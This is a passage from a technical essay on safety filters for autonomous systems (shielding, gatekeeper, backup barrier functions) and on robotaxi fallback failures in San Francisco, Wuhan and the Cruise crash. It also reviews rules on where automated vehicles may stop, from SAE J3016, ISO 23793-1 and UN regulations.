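Kim and colleagues also prove two results that don't depend on the choice of test. They define a filter's *filter-inactive set* as all states in which it leaves the nominal action unchanged, so a filter with a larger set accepts the nominal action in more states. I_MPS, I_GK and I_BCBF denote these sets for shielding, gatekeeper and the backup barrier function.

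The first result is

I_MPS ⊆ I_GK.

If shielding accepts the nominal action, then the candidate with a one-step nominal stretch is valid. Gatekeeper's search includes that candidate, so gatekeeper accepts the action too. Shielding is therefore a special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time.

The second result is

int(I_BCBF) ⊆ I_GK,

where "int" stands for the interior. A state is in the interior if the barrier function also leaves the nominal action unchanged in all recoverable states close to it.

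In the proof, the system starts in such a state and runs under the barrier filter. For a short time it stays among states where the filter changes nothing, so it moves exactly as it would under the nominal policy alone. The filter also keeps the system in the recoverable set, so the nominal policy can run for that short time and end in a state from which the backup works. This makes the candidate valid for gatekeeper.

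This argument can fail at the edge of I_BCBF. For example, when the car is travelling at 30 m/s exactly 75 m from the obstacle, only full braking can prevent a collision. If the nominal policy brakes fully in this one state but eases off immediately afterwards, the barrier function makes no correction at that instant. But following the nominal policy for any length of time takes the car out of the recoverable set, so gatekeeper finds no valid nominal stretch and switches to the backup. This exception hardly matters in practice, since the backup also brakes fully at that moment.

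In a real program, the search tries only multiples of a fixed time step, so it can miss a nominal stretch shorter than one step. The second result therefore strictly holds only for a continuous search.

A third simulation shows on a map how the sets differ. A robot moves at 2 m/s past a forbidden disc. The nominal policy follows a line on one side of the disc, and the backup leads to a line on the other side. From many positions in front of the disc, the robot would enter the disc if it crossed to the backup line at once, but it can cross safely after passing the disc. Gatekeeper accepts the nominal action in visibly more of these positions than the other two filters.

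Both results compare the filters in the same state. Over a whole run, the filters lead the system to different states, so the results don't guarantee that gatekeeper will intervene less in total or that the system will reach its goal.

### Safe for ever without getting anywhere

The shielded robot in the hallway satisfies every condition of the proof in the first section. It always has a safe action and the obstacle never hits it, but it can still go back and forth between the corridor and the pocket forever, because recursive feasibility does not guarantee that the robot completes its task.

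Disturbances can also cause a system to get stuck. Suppose gusts can push a helicopter up to 10 m off its planned path, and a filter accepts any plan that stays at least 10 m from a fire. The helicopter is following a plan that passes exactly 10 m from the fire when a gust pushes it 5 m closer. It is still safe, but any new plan would start only 5 m from the fire, so the filter rejects it. Agrawal and colleagues show that a system can then follow its old plan into the terminal set and stay there because the filter never accepts a new one. They avoid this by requiring a larger margin at each check, so that a new plan still has room after a disturbance, but the filter then rejects more plans that pass near the fire.

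A longer search solved the problem in the hallway. In the simplified corridor, the robot's last chance to turn back comes at 4 seconds and it reaches the goal at 6, so gatekeeper must search at least 2 seconds ahead. With a T_H of 1 second, gatekeeper would turn the robot round, as shielding does. Kim and colleagues warn that a short search or a coarse grid of switching times can make gatekeeper almost indistinguishable from shielding.

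A longer search requires more prediction as well as more computation. Shielding uses only the action the nominal policy proposes now, while gatekeeper needs a prediction of what the policy will do over the whole nominal stretch. A planner can supply a trajectory, and a computer can simulate a neural network, but nobody can reliably simulate a human driver's next ten seconds. The prediction of the obstacle must also stay accurate for the full length of the candidate, which is as long as 22 seconds in the hallway.

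Another remedy is to add a second backup. If the simplified corridor had another pocket 6 m beyond the first, a shield that could use either would let the robot reach the goal. Even from the goal, the robot could return to the second pocket in 2 seconds, and the obstacle would get there 2 seconds later. The filter would have to simulate both backups at many of its checks.

The backup policy in the hallway heads for the pocket even when the goal, the other refuge, is closer. If it drove to the nearer refuge instead, the shielded robot would also reach the goal in the simplified corridor, without a longer search. Gatekeeper's advantage in this test therefore comes partly from a weak backup policy. The nominal policy leads to a refuge that the backup policy does not use, and only gatekeeper exploits this.

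### How good the backup has to be

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, calculate how much a poor backup can cost. Let L be a penalty for deviating from the nominal trajectory, which is zero when there is no deviation. If gatekeeper starts its search at time t_k and switches to the backup at time t_s, the committed trajectory's total penalty exceeds that of the best possible safe trajectory by at most

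B = ∫ L dt, from t_s to t_k + T_H.

This holds because the committed trajectory matches the nominal one before the switch, so its cost there is zero, and because no trajectory has negative cost. The filter can compute B while it is running. A large B shows that the backup may add a lot to the mission's cost, though the best safe trajectory might add almost as much.

They also prove that if the backup is the best possible for every switching time, choosing the best switching time gives the best safe trajectory overall. But finding the best backup is a hard optimisation problem, so they recommend backups that are quick to compute and good enough.

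In a simulated formation flight, gatekeeper had to keep three aircraft out of 24 zones within reach of enemy weapons. The aircraft could not stop. The leader followed a safe path computed beforehand, and each follower's backup was to join that path by the shortest safe route. Only gatekeeper kept every aircraft out of the zones. Planning all three flights took 3.6 seconds in total with gatekeeper, compared with 9.5 seconds with an ordinary barrier function without a backup and 303 seconds with full trajectory optimisation.

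However, the simulation did not require the aircraft to avoid each other, which is a serious omission because the backup sends them all onto the same path.

### Tests on a cart, a wildfire and real quadrotors

Bastani's backup for the cart with the balancing pole used a neural network, the recovery policy, to bring the pole close to upright, and then a linear controller to hold it there. Bastani trained the recovery policy by reinforcement learning, starting from states that the nominal policy had reached.

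The recovery network doesn't need to be verified in advance, because the filter simulates it from each new state before relying on it. A badly trained network makes the filter more cautious but not less safe. The linear controller, however, needs a proof that it keeps the pole upright, and Bastani derived one for a polynomial approximation of the cart's equations. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the cart he simulated.

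The constant checking can slow training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a model learned from data and accepts states from which the backup succeeds with high probability. When its shield ran at every step, the checks took up most of the training time.

Agrawal and colleagues first tested gatekeeper on a simulated helicopter that had to fly along the edge of a growing wildfire. The fire would eventually reach a hovering helicopter, so the backup is to fly straight away from the fire, faster than it can spread, and the terminal set moves outwards with it. This backup requires a known upper limit on the fire's speed.

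The helicopter was supposed to fly at 15 m/s, about 100 m from the fire.

| Controller | Closest approach | Average distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal planner alone | 32 m inside the fire | 98 m | 15.1 m/s |
| FASTER, a planner with its own backup trajectories | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Blending of nominal and backup commands | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s |
| Gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s |

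FASTER kept the helicopter safe but trapped it in a pocket in the fire's edge. The blending filter, which mixes the two commands as Guardrails did on the VISTA, kept the helicopter much further from the fire than necessary. Gatekeeper kept it close to the target distance and speed, and each check took about 3.4 ms.

There is less evidence from physical machines. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) reports a flight by a team of small quadcopters that had to break formation and re-form. Replanning on board was too demanding, so gatekeeper computed the trajectories beforehand, and the quadcopters followed them using a motion-capture system. The flight shows that real aircraft can follow such trajectories, but the filter made no decisions in flight. The 2024 journal version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper reports a harder test, in which a real quadrotor flew among obstacles it detected during the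 flight.

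## Robotaxis whose fallback was unsafe: San Francisco, Wuhan and Cruise

The robot in the hallway could not safely stop because a moving obstacle would have hit it. Driverless taxis also operate around moving traffic, and in three incidents their fallback created a new danger or blocked the road.

In December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at intersections in San Francisco during a power cut and waited for remote workers to answer their requests for help. In March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

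### A stopped car in moving traffic

As the first section noted, a stopped car stays safe indefinitely only if nothing else on the road is moving. If a second car is coming up behind, the state also includes the gap g between the cars and the follower's speed w, and the new rule is that g must not fall below zero.

If the first car stays where it is, the gap g changes at rate −w, where w is the follower's speed. At g = 0 the gap is therefore still shrinking if the follower is moving, so the set of all states with the first car at rest and g ≥ 0 fails Nagumo's condition. This means the set is not control invariant and cannot serve as a terminal set. The first car's brakes cannot change this, because the gap now depends on the other driver's braking.

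A stopped car is safe only where the follower can stop as well. If the other driver reacts after τ seconds and then brakes at b, the gap at the moment the stopped car comes into view must be at least

wτ + w²/2b.

In a hypothetical case not based on any of the three incidents, a driver travelling at 30 m/s reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². She needs 120 m to stop, 45 m before she brakes and 75 m while braking. If a bend hides the stopped car until she is 90 m away, she hits it at about 19 m/s. At that sight distance, the stopped car is safe only if drivers approach at about 25 m/s or less.

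Reaction times can be much longer. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reviewed research on them for an analysis of the Cruise crash that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. Most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard directly ahead, but they take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who needs 3 seconds travels the whole 90 m before braking and hits the stopped car at full speed.

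The collision may still be avoidable if the stopped car can drive. If it pulls away at 3 m/s² as soon as the driver with the 1.5-second reaction time comes into view, she matches its speed while still about 12 m behind it. So the state can lie in the viability kernel even though it is outside the recoverable set of a backup that keeps the car stopped. A car whose driving software has shut down cannot pull away.

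A terminal set must also be safe indefinitely, but each driver who approaches a stopped car is a new risk. Suppose 20 cars a minute use the lane and one driver in 1,000 fails to notice a stationary car in time. In half an hour 600 drivers approach, and the chance of at least one collision is about 45%. A queue behind the stopped car slows the traffic next to it, but approaching drivers then have to notice the end of the queue.

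On a city street with a limit of 25 mph (11 m/s), the driver in the illustration needs only about 27 m to stop, and a stopped car is usually visible from that distance. The same fallback can therefore be acceptable on one road and dangerous on another. A proof of passive safety does not distinguish between the two because it ignores collisions after the robot has stopped.

### Wuhan: a whole fleet stops at once

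At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began to stop on major roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, according to a police statement reported by TechNode (2026). Witnesses described cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Firstpost, citing the traffic police, reported that 100 or more cars stopped. The police attributed the outage to a "system failure" and said passengers had left the cars safely and nobody was injured. On 1 April they were still investigating the cause.

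Reports of collisions are less certain. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of rear-ended cars, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes a clip that appears to show a highway crash. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports rear-end collisions as fact. The police found no injuries, so any collisions were probably minor.

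In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, a passenger named Zhou said that her car kept reporting a problem and advised her not to open the door. It stopped on an elevated road more than ten minutes into the trip, and she did not dare to get out. It took her a long time to reach customer service, which promised to send someone, but after an hour and a half nobody had come. Passing traffic police eventually rescued her. According to Internet Info Agency, the app still showed passengers' trips as running normally.

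The fallback was to stop in the lane, on the assumption that stopping is safe anywhere. An elevated expressway is one of the worst places to stop because traffic is fast, there may be nowhere to pull over, and passengers cannot easily walk away.

Whether the cars had a better option depends on what failed. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) says the stop was probably a built-in "minimal risk" response. Internet Info Agency cites unnamed experts who suspect a broken communication link. Both explanations are inferences that the police had not confirmed. If only the link had failed, the sensors, steering and brakes presumably still worked, and the cars could have driven slowly to the next exit. If the driving software had failed, an immediate stop may have been the only option.

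Cruise's cars had a ranking of fallbacks for this purpose. The Exponent analysis reproduces it as five "degraded states".

| State | What has failed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that affects driving | Finish the shift, then go for repair |
| 2 | A safety system, with a tolerable fault | Finish the trip under tighter limits, then return to the depot |
| 3 | Enough to put driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
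| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Slow down gradually and steer clear of high-risk areas such as intersections |
| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

In this ranking, a car stops in its lane only when it has no better option left. But the ranking applies to each car separately and does not cover the case where a hundred cars reach state 5 together.

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 had an independent 1% chance of failing that evening, about ten would fail, and the chance of 100 failures would be negligible. So although no cause has been published, the number of cars that stopped is strong evidence of a shared fault, which fits the police's description. Such a fault also overwhelms the help that each car's fallback relies on. A company that expects a few breakdowns an evening can send a driver to each, but not to 100 cars on expressways that those cars are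 blocking.

More staff would shorten the wait but would not make the lanes safer in the meantime. A better protection is to keep the fallback independent of anything the fleet shares. For example, if cars need permission from a central server to drive, each one should be able to reach a safe stopping place without the server.

### San Francisco: waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

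Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told city supervisors that the cars had performed well at first. The Voice of San Francisco reports that by evening the growing number of requests was overloading the system. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times during the disruption, for a total of at least 53 hours, and that people had to remove about 60 cars by hand. Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* says Waymo had just over 800 cars in the Bay Area, so many of them must have stopped more than once.

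The 1,600 stops and 7,000 crossings can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't measure the same thing. Some stops may have happened in traffic jams away from any dark signal, and Waymo does not say how many crossings needed a remote worker's confirmation. The crossings do show that the cars could physically handle a dark intersection, so many of the stopped cars probably lacked only permission to proceed.

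#### Help as a shared resource

The fallback was to stop and request help. It relied on someone responding in time, which depended on how many other cars were also requesting help.

Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars normally send 15, so the wait is short. If a blackout raises the rate to 25, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A car arriving at an intersection then has a much worse fallback than it had an hour earlier, although neither the car nor the intersection has changed. The queue is part of the state, but a filter that models only the car's surroundings omits it.

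Stopped cars can also generate further requests by blocking other cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. An answer to the rear car is useless until the front car moves, so answering requests in order of arrival can waste much of the capacity to answer them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that poor management of the queue made the delays worse. He also considers that the cars may have lost wireless communication or rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports an overload of requests, but the company does not explain how it prioritised them.

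The hotline for emergency services also became overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo blamed the surge in remote requests for delaying both the stalled cars and the people trying to remove them.

#### A danger outside the rules

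Most of these cars were stopped on city streets, where the risk of a fast rear-end collision is fairly low. Many of them were safe if judged only by whether they would hit something, but the harm came from what they blocked.

At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). GSMinfo reports that another car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that a crew on its way to the burning substation lost several minutes freeing a stuck car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

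In the first section's terms, the constraint set was too large. If it had excluded states in which a car blocks an intersection or an emergency route, stopping there would not have counted as safe, and the car would have had to look for another place to stop before asking for help.

The cars had better options at several points. A car could wait at the kerb before the intersection for a remote worker's answer. It could also cross without asking, as human drivers do. Waymo has moved in this direction by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross "more decisively". Crossing without asking reduces the dependence on remote workers but removes a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution.

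The company could also have withdrawn its fleet earlier. At 4 p.m. it was still telling reporters that it was serving the city, and it did not pause service until 6 p.m. It then directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. If it had paused service when the queue began to grow, fewer cars would have needed an answer.

#### What Waymo and its regulators did next

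Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, which license robotaxis in California, both said they were looking into the blackout. In the article, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could bring down the mobile network as well as the traffic lights. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for rules on remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures.

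At a hearing in March 2026, supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the city could rely on remote workers in the Philippines in an emergency. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage, and that Waymo could add remote assistants as demand rose (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The distance probably matters less than how quickly Waymo can add them, because demand in a blackout may grow faster than a company can call in staff. Waymo and the city agreed that first responders had been left with too much of the work of removing stalled cars.

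The problem recurred on 4 July 2026, when traffic broke down again, and Mahmood then submitted a letter of inquiry about it, according to KQED. In November, Waymo's cars again held up traffic during flooding. When more storms approached the following week, Waymo paused its entire San Francisco service from 4 a.m. on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Pausing the fleet is like braking at 85 m from the obstacle instead of 10 m, because the cars leave the road while their fallback still works. However, the pause also cancels rides that might have gone well.

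By then, California's DMV had also ordered Waymo off the state's freeways for a different reason. The order followed what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

In Wuhan and San Francisco, the cars stopped where they should have moved on. Cruise's car should have stayed where it had stopped, but it drove off again to find a better place.

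At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed Fifth Street in San Francisco against a red signal. A human-driven Nissan struck her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent used the Cruise car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
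| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | It hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Traction control reacts because her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 m |

The first impact was probably unavoidable once the Nissan had hit her. Exponent calculates that the robotaxi would have had to start braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed in its lane. A human driver would normally have needed longer than that just to react. The software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, but its planner did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent lists this as a contributing factor.

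#### How the car chose the wrong fallback

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on the collision's estimated severity. If the collision was more severe, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. If it was milder, the car would stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic, which could require it to drive on first.

The estimate depended on which side of the car had made contact. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the adjacent lane. The software did not track her position consistently and classified the collision as a side impact, so it selected the milder response.

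Even then, the car might have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in its map, so the software rejected the position and searched for another. Exponent calls the mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Recognising the woman as a pedestrian would not have helped, because the software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing its response.

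The fallback thus relied on the car correctly identifying what it had hit and where. A wide-angle camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. A fault monitor eventually stopped the car because one wheel was turning differently from the others. Exponent concludes that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

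#### Choosing a fallback when the state is uncertain

The pull-over would have been reasonable if, as the software had estimated, the person had been beside the car and the road ahead had been clear, but in the actual state it was dangerous as soon as the car moved. When the current state is uncertain, a filter has to choose a backup that works from every state consistent with its data.

After the impact, the better action was to stay stopped until somebody had checked where the pedestrian was. She could have been beside the car, in front of it or underneath, and pulling over would have been safe only if she was beside it and clear of the wheels. Staying stopped on a street with a 25 mph limit carried some risk of a rear-end collision, but it would not have dragged her in any of the three cases.

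Such a rule would also make cars block lanes after harmless contacts, for example with a rubbish bin. For an isolated collision, this is a minor drawback. A remote worker could check the camera images and clear the car to move, although the response may take a while, as it did during the San Francisco blackout.

#### The regulators' findings

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) halted Cruise's commercial driverless service on 24 October 2023. It found that the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Its description of the car's movement closely matches Exponent's, which is useful confirmation of Exponent's account because Cruise had hired the firm and supplied the data it used.

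The DMV also accused Cruise of concealing the second movement. It said the video it saw the day after the crash ended with the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video to regulators, but that several meetings had connection problems. The firm could not establish which video the DMV had seen. It also found that Cruise's staff had known about the dragging and had not mentioned it because they expected the video to "speak for itself".

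The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, found that two of Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging. It obtained a consent order that included penalties and closer oversight. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Department of Justice.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise said that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, so this claim was never tested for long on public roads.

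### Why stopping is often still the best fallback

The Cruise crash is a good argument for staying put. Another is that slowing down makes the impact far less violent if the car still hits someone. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 15 to 7.5 m/s loses three quarters of it.

Stopping in the lane is also simple, because it mainly requires working brakes. To pull over, a car has to find a free space, predict the traffic in between and know where the lane ends. On Fifth Street, a single wrong label in the map was enough to make the car drive off again. From 15 m/s, full braking at 6 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and about 19 m. If a car with failed sensors takes ten seconds to pull over at that speed, it travels 150 m.

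NHTSA reviewed incidents in which Cruise cars had become immobilised in traffic and found that none led to a crash or an injury (*ODI Resume*, 2024). It noted that the hazard lights came on automatically, which made the cars easier to detect, and that the risk depended heavily on where a car had stopped. This is the best evidence for stopping in these cases, but it comes from a city taxi service and is weak evidence about expressways. It also covers only crashes and injuries, so a fire engine stuck behind a stalled car would not count.

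The same investigation found that hard braking was more dangerous than standing still on the road. Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes involving hard braking, four of which injured a cyclist, pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The cars sometimes braked because the software had wrongly predicted a danger. A fallback that brakes hard whenever the software is unsure can therefore cause collisions before the car has stopped.

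A failing car should usually stop at once if it can no longer see or steer. Otherwise, it should first leave a fast lane or an intersection. A car that loses these abilities on an elevated road cannot safely drive on or stop. Designers can only prevent this by making cars leave such roads at the first sign of trouble. If Zhou remembered the warnings in Wuhan correctly, her car may have had several minutes to do so.

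## Rules on where an automated vehicle may stop

Regulators can impose two different duties on an automated vehicle. The stricter duty forbids it to enter any road where a fault would leave it without a safe place to stop, which is the condition from the first section with faults counted among the disturbances. The weaker duty allows it on such roads and only requires it to respond as safely as it can after a fault. A car that breaks down and stops in its lane on an elevated expressway without a shoulder may have met the weaker duty, but the stricter duty would have barred it from that road.

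Most of the current rules impose only the best-effort duty, and they generally accept a stop in a live traffic lane.

### What SAE and ISO mean by a safe stop

SAE J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International, defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. A Level 4 system only has to drive within its *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limits.

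An older edition, quoted in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), describes the minimal risk condition as one that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. The 2021 edition requires a "stable, stopped condition", according to *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* by García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues. A car that keeps moving slowly with its hazard lights on therefore no longer qualifies.

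Neither definition specifies where the car has to stop. Despite the word "minimal", the definition only requires the stop to reduce the risk, not to make it as low as possible. A car that stops in the fast lane because its cameras have failed is probably safer than one that keeps driving without them, so it meets the definition.

ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), a standard for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, covers the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a stop. It distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder. A lane stop can be a *straight stop*, in which the car brakes without steering to follow the lane, or an *in-lane stop*, in which it follows the lane as it slows. Reaching a better final position requires more of the car's systems to be working.

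| Manoeuvre | What still has to work | Where the car ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | Straight ahead |
| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering, lane detection | In its lane |
| Road-shoulder stop | All of these, and a view of the traffic beside and behind | On the shoulder |

A car that brakes in a straight line may leave its lane. If it enters a bend with a radius of 500 m at 20 m/s, holds its wheels straight and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 50 m. It is then about 2.5 m from the lane's centre, so nearly the whole car is outside a lane 3.5 m wide.

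The standard gives general principles for choosing a manoeuvre and allows the car to switch between types of manoeuvre. It does not cover how the car detects a fault or how engineers should design the wider system. A car can therefore perform every manoeuvre correctly and still drive on roads where no manoeuvre ends in a safe place.

### Ten seconds for the driver

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems for motorways. When the driver must take over again, the system issues a *transition demand*. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally in its lane and at no more than 4 m/s².

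Later amendments raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The system must therefore be able to drive for another 19 seconds after it asks for help. Designers have to make sure it asks while it can still do this, much as a safety filter has to intervene while its backup still works.

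The manoeuvre may end in a live motorway lane, and a car stopped there is not in a terminal set because other drivers can hit it. For foreseeable events, such as the end of a permitted stretch of road, Regulation 157 ensures that the car can reach its final state, but not that it can stay there safely.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. The rules are set out in two parallel texts, which GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26.

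Both rely more on the manufacturer's *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe, than on tests with fixed pass marks. The drafting group's Japanese co-chair explained this in March, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

The fallback duties themselves leave a lot open:

- The rules set out when a car must reach the condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that makes this explicit.
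- After leaving its operational design domain, a car must "aim" to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. This is how SAE put the duty in a proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).
- A car must not disrupt traffic unreasonably, and it needs some way to detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents such as police officers, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

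In May 2026, the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in two rows of an annex table. The same rows limit deceleration, to 4 m/s² in the May draft of the global technical regulation. Other parts of the drafts already used "mitigated risk condition", so the change looks like a late correction rather than a new duty. The new term is more accurate because a manufacturer must lower the risk but does not have to prove that the stop was the safest one possible.

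#### Stopping in a live lane

The UN rules allow a car to stop in a live lane. The proposed guidance lists this as one possible end state, along with stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. In each case, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Under the guidance, the choice should depend on the situation and the system's capabilities, but there is no list of circumstances that justify a lane stop.

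The drafters have not settled this question. In April they removed an earlier explanation of the fallback from the guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they did so because they had not fully explored how the fallback should differ between cars with and without a person ready to take over.

Regulators may also not learn of many unsafe stops. A manufacturer must report when a car fails to reach the condition. But according to an April SAE comment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it does not have to report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and the regulation does not define an unsafe place. On this reading, a car that stops in the fast lane of an expressway, as some did in Wuhan, counts as having reached the condition.

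If a car would often have to stop on such a road, an approval authority could still find the risk unreasonable and reject the car's safety case. The UN texts therefore allow for the stricter duty but do not state it explicitly.

China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 goes further in one respect by requiring even a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A car that can change lanes can often leave the fast lane, but it still needs a place to stop.

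### Smith's case for a floor

Bryant Walker Smith objects to definitions that depend on what a particular system can do. In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he proposes splitting the minimal risk condition in two. The *attainable* condition is the best stop the system can make, given its own faults and the state of the rest of the vehicle and the road. The *expected* condition is the stop a working system should make with the same vehicle on the same road.

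The expected condition requires, at a minimum, that the car stop outside an active travel lane unless the driving environment or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

| What happens | Attainable stop | Expected stop | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | In the lane | In the lane | No |
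| The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors | In the lane | On the shoulder | Yes |

A car with a broken driveshaft may be unable to reach the shoulder even if its driving system is perfect. After the collision with the deer, the engine, steering and brakes still work and the shoulder is free, but the system cannot detect whether its path is clear. Smith notes that a human driver blinded in such a crash might also stop in the lane. Unlike a human, however, a car can be built with spare sensors.

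His main argument is that Level 4 is meaningless without a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. If the condition is whatever stop a system can reach, then any system that can stop will always reach it. A system that can only stop in its own lane would count as Level 4, even though stopping in lane is what a Level 3 system has long typically done when its driver does not respond.

The floor also prevents poor design from lowering the standard. Suppose two cars lose their main power supply next to an empty shoulder. The one with a backup supply pulls over, and the other stops where it is. Both would meet a standard based on what each system can do, but the car without backup power would fail under Smith's definition.

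Smith concedes that the driving system is hard to distinguish from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator could belong to either, particularly in a car designed for automation from the start. However, J3016 already makes such a distinction elsewhere, so his proposal does not create the problem.

In the first section's terms, the floor removes live lanes from the terminal set and adds them back only when the vehicle or the road leaves no alternative. This is stricter than current rules but weaker than the full formal condition. On a long bridge without a shoulder, a car can never stop outside the lane, so under Smith's wording of the exception it could drive onto the bridge, stop in its lane after a fault, and still meet the floor.

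### When a floor could make things worse

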